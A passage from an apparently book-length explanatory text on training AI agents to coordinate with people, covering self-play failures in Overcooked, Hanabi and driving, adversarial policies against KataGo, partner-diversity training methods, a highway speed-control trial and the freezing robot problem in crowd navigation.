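Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the agents' habits during the game. For example, after picking up a soup in one narrow kitchen, the self-play agents always went right and then down, even when a person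 was standing in the way and going down and then right would have worked as well. People could learn this habit and keep the corner free, but the human model couldn't learn, so it kept blocking the path.

A person who adapts to the policy makes it look better than it is. A simulated partner that never learns can therefore exaggerate a failure. In two of the kitchens, the human model imitated people poorly, and the agent trained with it had less of an advantage.

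These experiments mix the effects of high expectations with those of other faults in self-play. A planner that had no training separates them better. It computed a nearly optimal plan for both players, took the first step, watched what its partner did, and planned again. It could plan from any position, so none was unfamiliar to it. In the two kitchens where the computation was feasible, it scored even higher with a copy of itself than the self-play agents had with theirs, but its score dropped drastically with the human model. Much of the loss seemed to come from timing, since it planned for a partner who moved efficiently and people play much more slowly.

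When a learned policy breaks, the agent can be seen leaving a job for its partner and carrying on as if the partner were about to do it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the best plan is for the human to add the last onion to a pot while the agent serves a finished soup, but the human goes to get a plate instead. An agent that expects perfect play assumes the human will turn round, so it goes to fetch a plate too. Delays of this kind are quite predictable. A model of a human, built from a handful of recorded games, exposed this fault, so the designer could have found it without inviting anyone to test the agent.

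### One surprise and no way back

Self-play trains a policy only on situations that its own habits produce, so a single harmless choice by a human partner can take it outside its training. In one kitchen in a cooking game, there are two pots, and the self-play agents learned to use only the top one, while people use both. When a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup that never came from the top one.

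The harm done by an unfamiliar action from the partner depends on whether the policy recovers afterwards. Suppose that at each step of a 400-step game there is one chance in a thousand that the partner does something the policy has never seen. If the policy wastes that step and then recovers, it loses 0.4 steps per game on average. If it never recovers, it also loses all the remaining steps, for an average loss of about 70. In a game half as long, the average losses are 0.2 and about 19 steps.

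If a policy doesn't recover from an early surprise, every later step suffers. With a chance δ of a surprise at each step and T steps in the game, a policy that recovers loses δT. For one that doesn't, the loss approaches δT²/2 as δ gets smaller, so doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the loss. Real policies fall between these two cases. Their own mistakes can also lead to more strange situations, which makes recovery less likely. A short demonstration can easily miss the problem because it ends before the errors accumulate.

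In planning experiments in Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues gave a planner a model of its partner. The planner did well when the model was exactly right. When they instead gave it a human model trained on the other half of the recordings, the pair often fell into a loop that lasted for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Both sides chose their moves without any randomness, so once they returned to an earlier position, they repeated everything that had followed it. A modest error in prediction was enough to cause this, even though the models came from the same kind of recordings.

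A planner isn't trained, so this comparison shows how errors build up, but not how narrow training starts them. The human models also sometimes got stuck, repeatedly walking into each other without moving, so the researchers had to add a rule that made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

Repetition and idle waiting are the visible signs that a policy has broken down. They can appear with no person present, and people may even cut them short. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually relied on everyone going round in one particular direction. When a person went the other way, the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. Two machines with fixed rules might have stayed stuck until the round ended.

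A stalled agent may be unable to handle an unfamiliar situation, or it may be waiting for its partner to do something people don't do. A tester can find out which by having two copies of the policy play on from a position in a game between people. If the copies continue smoothly, the policy can handle the position, and the problem is how it expects people to act. If they also stall, the training didn't cover enough situations.

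Carroll and colleagues considered whether unfamiliar situations could explain all their results. A human model acts more randomly than a trained agent, so training with it might help only because the policy encounters more situations. They thought this was unlikely to be the full explanation, partly because the planner had failed despite having no gaps in its experience. They accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost score. Each of their 2019 agents had trained in only one kitchen.

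Training with varied partners doesn't always teach a policy to play well with new ones. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained Hanabi agents with programs whose rules imitate human play. Most agents learned to play well only with the partners they had trained with, although training with one particular partner produced a much more general policy.

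### Opponents who search for a weakness

In the cases so far, the partner upset the policy by accident, but an opponent can do it deliberately by looking for situations that the policy handles badly and steering the game towards them. Zero-sum games are in principle the safest setting in which to face such an opponent, because of the floor v, but the floor protects only a player who has found the best plan, and nobody can compute that plan in a game as complicated as Go. Idealised forms of self-play converge in theory on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but training in practice stops well short of that.

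Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but had no access to the network's inner workings. It had to follow the ordinary rules of Go.

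The first adversary got KataGo to end games too early, and training it took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched with a simple hand-written rule. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched version, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. This one found a deeper flaw, a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudges.

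The attacking program won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than the best human players. More search time helped KataGo only partly. It still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment.

The adversary that beats KataGo is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. KataGo beats professionals, who are much stronger than those amateurs, so ranking players by average strength wouldn't reveal the weakness. It shows up during the game, when KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the moves and then lowers it sharply, often one move before the decisive loss.

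People could repeat the adversary's wins. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time with no computer help. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the same approach against several other leading programs. The adversary won only 6.1% of games against one program it hadn't trained on and 3.5% against another, whereas the expert understood the idea behind its moves and could adapt it.

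Human unpredictability does not explain these losses well. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing KataGo since 2019 without finding the flaw, as far as Wang and colleagues know. A computer program found it, and people then won by using much the same strategy in game after game.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from the dangerous kind of position. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training against the improved program, the adversary used a slightly different version of the same trick to win 47% of games at the setting where it had once won 97%.

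In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, including that one after more than twice as much of this practice. A new adversary won 91% of games against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023 by using an entirely different kind of trick, though it did less well when KataGo searched longer. Another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo used a very large search.

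For their second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for that version, beat it 81% of the time at a moderate search setting. The third defence used a different type of neural network, but the old kind of attack still worked.

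The defences stopped the known attacks and made new ones harder to find, particularly when KataGo searched longer, but they didn't produce a program that had learned the general idea behind them. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, and Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily learn to defend against all of them. Since the type of network wasn't to blame, they regard self-play as a likely cause, because a program that only plays an equally strong copy that chooses moves the same way may never explore these positions. The newest program in these tests dates from May 2024, so later versions of KataGo may hold up better.

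It is unclear how far this carries over to other systems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier settings to defend, since the programs are far better than people and an attacker has few legal moves to choose from. People on a road or in a chat window have many more options. But the attackers in Go had the large advantage of unlimited practice against a copy that never changed. A driver who meets one robot taxi has much less chance to experiment, though a trick that works on one car will probably work on the rest of its fleet until the next update.

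## Training a policy for partners it has never met

Self-play leaves a policy unprepared for strangers because its only partner is a copy of itself. To prepare it, the designer has to change who it trains with, what it is rewarded for, or both. The training partners can imitate recorded people, or they can be artificial and differ from one another. The designer can also keep self-play but penalise behaviour that doesn't look human, or train a policy that infers its partner's habits as they interact. Most tests of these choices use the video game Overcooked or simulated traffic, and several include no people.

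### Copying recorded people

Behavioural cloning builds a training partner from recordings of people. The designer collects pairs (o, a), where o is what a person could observe and a is what they did next, and trains a network τ to give the recorded actions a high probability by minimising −Σ log τ(a | o). The designer then freezes this clone and trains the policy alongside it, so only the policy adapts.

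A clone copies human habits that a designer might not think of. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) observed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that people playing Overcooked rarely move. An agent that trains with a clone gets practice with a partner who stands still, which hardly ever happens in self-play.

A clone's main weakness is that its small errors add up. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, cloned drivers from 30 minutes of Waymo's traffic recordings. At each moment the clone chose among 651 combinations of steering and acceleration. In recorded situations, it matched the recorded choice 97–99% of the time. But when it drove one car through short scenes it had not trained on, making 80 decisions in each, it reached its destination in only 44% of them, left the road in 19%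 and hit another vehicle in 14%.

At 98% accuracy, a clone departs from the recorded choice about 1.6 times in 80 decisions. Each departure can put the car somewhere no recorded driver went, where the clone has nothing to copy. Some of the failures also come from the recordings, because Cornelisse and Vinitsky had to estimate the drivers' actions from the movements of their cars. When they replayed those estimates exactly, more than 12% of the cars still left the road.

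### Partners that make mistakes or react slowly

A designer without recordings can write a formula for human error. The noisily rational model assumes that people usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones, and that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

An action's value is how much it helps the person, and β sets how reliably they choose high-value actions. For example, a cook in Overcooked might choose between adding an onion to the pot (value 10), fetching a plate (value 8) and standing still (value 0).

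| β | Adds an onion | Fetches a plate | Stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 98% | 2% | almost never |

The policy then trains with a partner that draws its actions from these probabilities. This takes little compute and teaches the policy not to rely on its partner playing perfectly.

The Boltzmann formula draws each action independently, but people repeat their mistakes. At β = 0.5, a cook who faces the same choice three times has a 0.27³, or about 2%, chance of fetching a plate every time. If instead 27% of cooks always fetch a plate and the rest never do, the chance is 27%. A policy trained with independent errors rarely encounters such a cook, so its training gives it little incentive to stop waiting for the onion. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) addresses this by drawing a whole policy for the simulated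 person, so that someone who makes a mistake tends to keep making it. The formula also needs a value for every action, so a person whose goals differ from the designer's assumptions will seem more careless than they are.

Slowness is a different kind of limit, since a slow partner may choose the right action too late. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, built partners with human speed limits for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. In their version, one player fires the main engine and the other fires the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. The training works like this:

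1. Give each partner its own reaction time and eyesight. On average it sees the game 80–110 milliseconds late, its key presses take another 60–80 milliseconds to act, and it then pauses for 120–150 milliseconds. It notices a change in speed or tilt only above a threshold taken from research on human vision.
2. Train each partner alone to fly the whole craft under these limits.
3. Freeze 45 such partners and train the policy to run the main engine while they run the side thrusters.

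Simmons and colleagues compared the partners with 20 people who played alone. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the limited partners 1.62 times and ordinary trained agents 6.12 times. The limits therefore removed most of the excess presses, but the partners still reacted too quickly, beginning to correct a tilt after 131 milliseconds, compared with 286 for people. People also varied much more than the partners did in how long they held the main engine on.

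With simulated partners from other training methods, the new policy scored about as well as policies from the best existing methods. Unlike those policies, it scored higher with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with its own kind. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the slow partners are the hardest to play with. Simmons and colleagues plan to study 100 people playing with these policies, but so far all the evidence on teamwork comes from simulated partners.

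### A varied group of self-play partners

Strouse and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost and privacy problems of recording people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, gets its variety from self-play itself:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, separately and from different random starting points, so that they can settle on different conventions.
2. Save each agent at three stages: before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives beginners, average players and experts.
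3. Freeze all of them and train one new policy to score as highly as possible with partners drawn at random from the group.

The corridor example shows why this helps. Suppose 16 of the 32 robots learned to pass right and 16 to pass left. With these partners, always passing right averages 0.5 and waiting averages 0.9. Training therefore favours waiting, even though it ranked last in self-play. But the method depends on the group being mixed. If the robots' own training had led 30 of the 32 to pass right, always passing right would score 0.94 and beat waiting again.

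With the saved beginners among its training partners, the new policy averaged 10.6 deliveries per game when paired with a cloned human it had not trained with. A version trained only with the finished experts averaged 4.7. Also varying the design of the partners' networks brought no further gain.

In an online study, 114 people played 20 one-minute games with agents trained by different methods. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored higher than those trained by self-play, in a group of agents that learn together, or with a model that imitates human play. People also preferred them to all three. The Fictitious Co-Play agents used the two cooking pots almost equally, as people do, whereas the others strongly favoured one pot, the same habit that left Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents waiting at the wrong pot.

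Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated game might need an unrealistically large group of partners. The method also assumes that the designer knows what people are trying to achieve. Training with every kind of skill and convention does not help if people want to cook a different dish from the one the designer expected.

### Other-play

A designer can also discourage arbitrary conventions directly. Many games have symmetries, ways of relabelling things that leave the rules and scores unchanged. In Hanabi, for example, swapping red with blue everywhere gives an equivalent game. Other-play, the method of Hu and colleagues, relabels the game at random for one of the two players during training. Training maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)), where J is the expected score, π¹ and π² are the players' policies, and φ is a random symmetry. A code such as "red means discard" no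 longer improves the score, because the partner may see blue instead.

In the ten-lever game, relabelling makes the nine best levers impossible to tell apart, so a policy trained with other-play chooses the tenth, which can be recognised however the levers are labelled.

Other-play needs a list of symmetries, which is easy to write for a card game but hard for a road. It also assumes a partner who prepared in the same way, which can lower its score with people in the corridor. Right and left are mirror images, so two agents that both decide to pass match only half the time. If both follow the same rule, their best strategy is to wait with a probability of 31% and pass otherwise, for an average score of 0.62. But always waiting would score 0.9 with people who pass right 70% of the time and left 30%. The assumption may help explain why other-play had no clear advantage over hand-written rules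 in Siu and colleagues' Hanabi study.

### Many kitchens and blocked squares

An agent trained by self-play in one kitchen of a cooking game can memorise that kitchen. It might learn to walk three squares left and press a button without learning that it is fetching a plate. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept self-play but generated a new kitchen for each game, so memorised routes and arbitrary habits about who walks where stopped working. They found that agents trained this way also worked better with unfamiliar partners, although the agents had played only with copies of themselves.

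Jha and colleagues tested the agent trained in varied kitchens with people in two kitchens it had never seen, with 40 people in each. It scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play, which had trained in those kitchens, but lower than E3T, a method in which the training partner is a copy that sometimes acts at random. People still rated the agent as better to work with than E3T. It collided with them less often and got out of their way, which Jha and colleagues think may have lowered its score when the person was playing badly. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, which each trained in a single kitchen, both scored zero in 100 new kitchens.

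Training in varied kitchens does not remove conventions completely. When Zhang and Liang put several agents trained this way in the same position, holding an onion below a pot, some tended to move left and others to go to the pot. They therefore trained a new policy across many kitchens with such agents, including early versions, as its partners. The policy also had to predict the state of the game one step later, which it cannot do well without anticipating its partner. Leaving out this prediction task lowered the scores. In two kitchens not used in training, 73 people scored higher with the new policy than with any of five others, including Fictitious Co-Play and the agent trained with varied kitchens alone, and found it less frustrating.

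Generating new kitchens is easy in a game whose code the designer controls, but few real workplaces come with a generator. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get a similar effect in a single kitchen:

1. Pick a state that agents have visited in training, such as standing on a particular square, and subtract points from an agent that enters it or comes close.
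2. Train a partner that knows which state is blocked. It has to find another way to do the job, such as walking round the other side of the counter.
3. Let the policy itself play half its games with copies and half with these partners. It gets the ordinary score and does not know what the partner is avoiding.
4. Repeat with other states, but choose essential ones less and less often. A partner that can never pick up a plate is not much use as practice.

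State blocking produces training partners that are competent but play in unusual ways. Random actions would not produce such partners. The benefit is clearest in a game where four agents must each reach a different one of four goals. There are 24 ways to divide up the goals, and agents trained by self-play learn only one. They scored 990 with copies of themselves but 77 with agents from other training runs. With unfamiliar agents, Fictitious Co-Play scored 236 and state blocking scored 957.

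In a study with 40 people, state blocking outscored six other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, E3T and varied kitchens, in all five standard kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and participants, who did not know which method they were playing with, rated the teamwork as smoother. However, Kang and colleagues tuned their method separately for each environment, and it did worse when the penalty was too large or too many states were blocked. Nor does it fully solve the problem when the partners are machines. In one kitchen with a long central counter, it scored 246 with copies of itself but 168 with agents from other training runs.

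### Self-play held close to human driving

In traffic, self-play has no reason to prefer the left or the right side of the road. Copies can also drive much closer together than a person would tolerate. Cloned drivers have human habits but crash too often. Cornelisse and Vinitsky combine the two in a method called human-regularised PPO. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a common training algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. The new policy π trains by self-play to maximise

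reward − λ × D(τ ‖ π)

where τ is the cloned human and λ sets how much the resemblance matters. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the clone's:

D(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a) × log(τ(a) / π(a)), summed over all actions a

Suppose the clone brakes 80% of the time in some situation and coasts 20% of the time. A policy that brakes 70% of the time has a divergence of 0.03. The divergence rises to 0.83 if the policy brakes 20% of the time, and to 3.2 if it brakes 1% of the time. The penalty is mild for small differences but severe for a policy that almost never does what people usually do.

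The only reward was one point for reaching the destination. Cornelisse and Vinitsky left out the rules of the road because they wanted the policy to learn those from the human data. The table shows results from 10,000 unseen scenes. In half the tests, copies of the policy drove every car. In the other half, the policy drove one car and the rest repeated their recorded movements, a test known as log replay.

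| Training | Reached goal among copies | Collided among copies | Reached goal among recordings | Collided among recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 49% | 14% | 44% | 14% |
| Plain self-play | 86% | 9% | 67% | 27% |
| Human-regularised self-play | 87% | 6% | 76% | 15% |
| Human-regularised, trained among recordings | 77% | 10% | 73% | 11% |

A policy trained with plain self-play drove well among copies of itself, but its collision rate tripled among recorded human drivers. Adding the penalty nearly halved that rate, and the cars still reached their goals almost as often. With λ set to 0.06, they also stayed 60% closer to the paths that human drivers had taken. The policy mostly did not pick up the clone's faults, because the self-play reward taught it to stay on the road.

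The paper's headline success rate of 93% comes from driving with copies of the policy in the 200 training scenes, so 76% is the more relevant figure for driving among people. Even that figure does not measure performance on a real road, because the policy has never driven among live human drivers. Recorded cars cannot brake or swerve, so they may hit the policy's car if it slows down where the original driver did not. Cornelisse and Vinitsky also emphasise that self-play reached the goal more often than training directly among recordings. But self-play also collided more often (15% against 11%), so the better choice depends on how much a collision counts.

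### Driving from self-play alone, at a much larger scale

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) found that self-play can prepare a driving policy for human traffic without any recordings of human driving, contrary to what these results suggest. They trained the policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic. Their simulator produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single computer with eight graphics processors.

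The policy beat the best earlier results on three public driving benchmarks: CARLA, nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Some of these tests placed it in recorded real-world scenes among human drivers. In the team's own simulator, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

This is strong evidence that a policy can be prepared for human traffic without human data. But the tests were all in simulation. The other vehicles followed recordings, simple driving rules or copies of the policy, so none of them could react as a person would, for example by getting annoyed with the car or taking advantage of it. The tests also didn't involve a physical car, whose cameras can miss a cyclist.

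Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' experiment also differs from Cornelisse and Vinitsky's in more than scale. They varied the simulated drivers' vehicles and the weights in their rewards, so one driver might care more about comfort and another about speed. Although a single network controlled every driver, the partners still varied. The reward also covered things like keeping to the lane and obeying traffic lights, so the designers supplied many of the conventions that human drivers follow, whereas a kitchen has no marked lanes. Measuring how much the varied partners and the supplied conventions each contribute would require removing them one at a time at the same scale.

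### Adapting to the partner during the encounter

The policies described so far can learn about a partner only within a single game, if at all. A policy that keeps track of a particular partner across games could do better than one that plays safe with everyone. In the corridor, it could learn which colleagues always pass on the left.

In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) use a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. They first trained 36 partners with odd preferences, such as disliking plates or preferring to stand still. For each partner, they trained an agent to respond to it as well as possible. The transformer then learned from recordings of these pairs. Given several past games and a new position, it had to predict what the well-matched agent would do next. In use, it starts with no record of its partner and keeps the five most recent games. Its weights stay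 fixed, so it adapts without further training.

With simulated partners, the policy improved over about the first 15 games. When the researchers switched the partner without warning, it took one to six games to recover. It performed worse when it remembered more than five games, probably because the partner had changed since the older ones.

In a study that used one ring-shaped kitchen, 36 people played eight games in a row with each of four agents. The transformer had the highest average score, 63.5 compared with 53.0 for the next best agent, and half of the participants chose it as the best partner. Playing eight games in a row suits the transformer because it learns from earlier games, which a robot would not have when meeting someone for the first time.

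Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, adapt within a game. They train a network to compress a stretch of play into a few numbers, from which it can predict the player's next actions. Players with similar numbers form a type, and a policy learns the best response to each type. During a game, the program keeps a weight for every type and updates it after each action by the partner:

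new weight ∝ old weight × (probability the type gave to that action)^η

where η sets how fast it learns. Suppose there are two types with equal weights, η is 1, and the partner does something that type A does 60% of the time and type B 20%. The weights become 0.75 and 0.25. After five such actions, type A has more than 99% of the weight.

That confidence becomes a problem if the partner changes strategy. After 50 actions that fit type A, it would take 51 equally clear actions that fit type B to put type B ahead. Li and colleagues therefore move a small share of the weight back to all types after every action. If the share is 10%, type B's weight never falls below 5%, and three such actions are enough to put it ahead.

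This policy's teams scored higher than those of two other methods in a test with 119 people in three kitchens. However, the policy can only recognise types of partner that resemble those it trained with. It also did worse than a simpler agent when paired with simulated partners in a kitchen where each player can reach only half of what they need. Many of its training partners in that kitchen were unhelpful, so it rarely scored during training and had little to learn from.

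### Comparing the results with real people

The table leaves out every result that comes from simulated partners.

| Training choice | Study | People | Setting | Team score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned human as partner | Carroll and colleagues | 60 | 5 kitchens | Best in 3, level with the best in 2 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Strouse and colleagues | 114 | 5 kitchens | Above self-play and the cloned-partner method |
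| Other-play | Siu and colleagues | 29 | Hanabi | No clear difference from hand-written rules |
| Varied kitchens | Jha and colleagues | 80 | 2 kitchens | Above Fictitious Co-Play, below E3T |
| Varied kitchens and partners | Zhang and Liang | 73 | 2 kitchens | Above 5 other methods |
| State blocking | Kang and colleagues | 40 | 5 kitchens | Above 6 other methods |
| Coordination transformer | Wang, Chuang and colleagues | 36 | 1 kitchen | Above 3 other methods |
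| Learned latent strategies | Li and colleagues | 119 | 3 kitchens | Above 2 other methods |

Nearly every winning method won in a study run by its own inventors, who also trained the agents it was compared with. The studies used different versions of Overcooked and different rivals, so the table should not be read as a ranking. None of them compares the most recent methods with each other. The studies do suggest that variety in training can replace human data in a small game.

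Human-regularised driving, the partners with human reaction times and large-scale self-play driving are missing because the studies described here did not test them with people. Testing with people matters because results with simulated partners can rank agents in the wrong order. In the ring-shaped kitchen, Wang, Chuang and colleagues also tested their agents with simulated partners. An agent called HSP, which had trained with partners with odd preferences, scored 41.1 and the transformer scored 38.3. With people, HSP came last with 40.5 and the transformer came first with 63.5. The differences between agents' scores with simulated partners were small compared with the variation between training runs, but a designer relying on those scores would have had no reason to choose the transformer.

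The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), by Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, is a public contest in which AI agents play Hanabi with simulated human partners. The researchers trained these partners on a large collection of human games and keep them on their own server, so that entrants can play with them but cannot train on them. Entrants receive only 3,079 human games, which favours methods that need little data. Among the first agents tested in the two-player game, one trained with off-belief learning did best, although it had used no human games.

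The contest's results are easier to repeat than those of tests with people. But a good result shows only that an agent works with the programs standing in for people. If those programs have lost the conventions that only people use, as Fukushima and Puphal's imitation programs had, an agent that cannot use or recognise a finesse will not score any worse for it.

### One hundred cars in rush-hour traffic

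In November 2022, researchers tested a learned policy among ordinary drivers by putting 100 cars with automated speed control into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. They aimed to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which form when one driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and the slowdown travels back through the traffic. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the training.

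The policy's main inputs were the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. It adjusted the speed through the car's cruise control while a person steered. The researchers trained it in a simulation that replayed recorded driving from the same motorway. The replayed car ahead could not react to the policy, but this matters less here than at a junction, because drivers seldom react to the car behind. Drivers in other lanes, however, will move into a gap that grows too large, so the training had to discourage long gaps as well as short ones.

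Roadside cameras tracked the surrounding traffic, and the researchers estimated fuel use from the cars' movements. In a 2025 account of the trial, they report a trend towards 15–20% lower energy use around the controlled cars. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would give, because it compares drivers who happened to be near a controlled car with drivers further away, and the two groups may have driven in different traffic.

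The trial put a learned policy among thousands of people who had not agreed to take part and did not know how it behaved. This was possible because the policy controlled very little and never had to merge, cross a junction or negotiate right of way.

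## Acting when it is unclear what a person will do

The cars on Interstate 24 only had to follow the vehicle ahead. A merging car or a robot crossing a busy room often has to act before it is clear whether a person will make way. Better training can improve the system's prediction, but the prediction is still a probability, so the system needs a rule for turning it into an action.

A simple rule compares going ahead with waiting. Suppose that going ahead gains G if the person leaves the path clear and loses L if they don't. If q is the probability that the path stays clear, going ahead is better on average when qG > (1 − q)L, which means

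q > L / (G + L)

In the corridor, passing instead of waiting gains 0.1 or loses 0.9, which gives the same threshold as before, 0.9.

### The freezing robot problem

The same robot might face ten pedestrians, each of whom leaves the path clear with probability 0.9. If they do so independently, all ten leave it clear with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A robot that requires 0.9 therefore waits, and if the crowd doesn't thin out, it never moves. The rule put a high value on waiting because waits in the corridor are short, which isn't true in such a crowd.

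Once a crowd is complicated enough, a robot's planning program classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves, although a usable path typically exists. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. They argue that imprecise prediction has little to do with it, although engineers had tried to solve it by predicting each person's movements more precisely.

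Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose the program could predict exactly where everyone would walk and treated those paths as fixed. Each extra person would leave less free floor, so the robot's best remaining path would get worse until there was none left. Uncertainty only makes this happen sooner, because a vague prediction covers more floor than an exact one. Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot into a long detour when they would have been willing to let it through.

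The figure of 0.35 applies only if the pedestrians act independently of each other and do not react to the robot. If the ten are friends who move together and leave the path clear 90% of the time, the probability is 0.9. People get through dense crowds because they make room for each other. Suppose that nine out of ten people who would have been in the way step aside when they see the robot coming. Each person then leaves the path clear with probability 0.99, and all ten do so with probability 0.904 even if they decide independently, which is just enough for the robot to go.

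Trautman and Krause built this mutual adjustment into a method called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, which here are the paths that someone might walk. The method works like this:

1. Predict a range of paths for each person separately, and for the robot given its destination.
2. Draw many combinations, each with one path per person and one for the robot.
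3. For every pair in a combination, and at every moment, multiply the combination's weight by 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²). Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how close is too close, and α sets how strongly closeness counts.
4. Find the most probable combination and take the robot's first step in it. Repeat when new observations arrive.

With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two paths meet at the same spot, 0.40 if they are h apart and 0.99 if they are 3h apart. Combinations of paths that include a collision become very improbable, which favours combinations where everyone, including the robot, changes course slightly. If someone keeps walking straight ahead, the observations soon outweigh the assumption of cooperation and the robot goes around that person.

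### What happened in real crowds

Trautman and Krause first tested their method on recordings of people entering and leaving a building, where it chose paths about as good as the pedestrians' own, or better. Recorded people can't react to a robot, so the test did not show that anyone would make way for one.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman, Ma and colleagues sent a robot six metres across a university cafeteria at lunchtime, collecting 488 runs over about three months. The diners had not rehearsed, although signs at the doors warned them about the robot. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was doing anything to avoid a collision, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

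| Planning program | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperative, one destination per person | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperative, several possible destinations | 108 | 19% |

The program that didn't assume people would cooperate had trouble finding a clear path through the crowd, so it tried to send the robot along the walls. The robot couldn't steer precisely enough for that, and many runs ended in an emergency stop. Assuming too little cooperation therefore put the robot in more danger than assuming some.

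A fourth program drove straight towards the goal and slowed or stopped whenever it predicted a collision. It was safe on every run by design, but it could not get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. The best cooperative program crossed nearly as fast as people steering the robot by remote control, though the operators did better at every density. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where diners stood almost shoulder to shoulder, the cooperative programs failed too.

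The operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how the crowd behaved. Diners hardly noticed the robot in its original form once the room filled up, and people can't make way for a robot they haven't seen, so the researchers gave it a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

Later experiments suggest that better predictions of people's movements don't necessarily make a robot better at moving among them. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) compared a neural network with the crude assumption that everyone keeps their current speed and direction. The researchers tested both on a robot in a small laboratory space. Some participants walked naturally, some walked straight ahead and left the robot to avoid them, and some turned back abruptly. When the researchers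 scored only the best of 20 predictions from the network, it was more accurate in all three cases. With a single prediction, it was more accurate only among the people walking naturally. Neither version of the network made the robot detectably safer or faster, though with 10 to 20 trials per condition, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

A larger study also gives reason to doubt how much a robot can rely on people to cooperate. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, had 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse build towers of coloured blocks, two at a time, while a robot drove between their tables. The researchers kept the robot's controller the same but tested five ways of predicting people, ranging from ignoring them completely to a planner that assumed they would share the work of avoiding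 collisions. The cooperative planner did not improve on the simpler methods. People often did not cooperate in return, and the robot's performance suffered. When the robot was more efficient, people were often slower and less comfortable.

The cafeteria result may still be correct. The people in the newer study had a task to finish in a cramped space, which may have made them less willing to step aside than someone choosing lunch. The newer study does show that willingness to make way depends on the place and the task, so a designer would have to measure it in the building where the robot will work.

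A robot can also rely on people less by following those who are already moving in a useful direction, as *HiCrowd* (2026) describes. The people in front open up a path whether or not they have noticed the robot. In tests, this greatly reduced freezing, while other methods often got stuck in dense oncoming crowds. It helps less when nobody is going the robot's way. It is hard to judge how far any of these results extend to denser crowds because, as *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out, many demonstrations don't report tests at densities beyond those used in development.

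### Planning for the other driver's response

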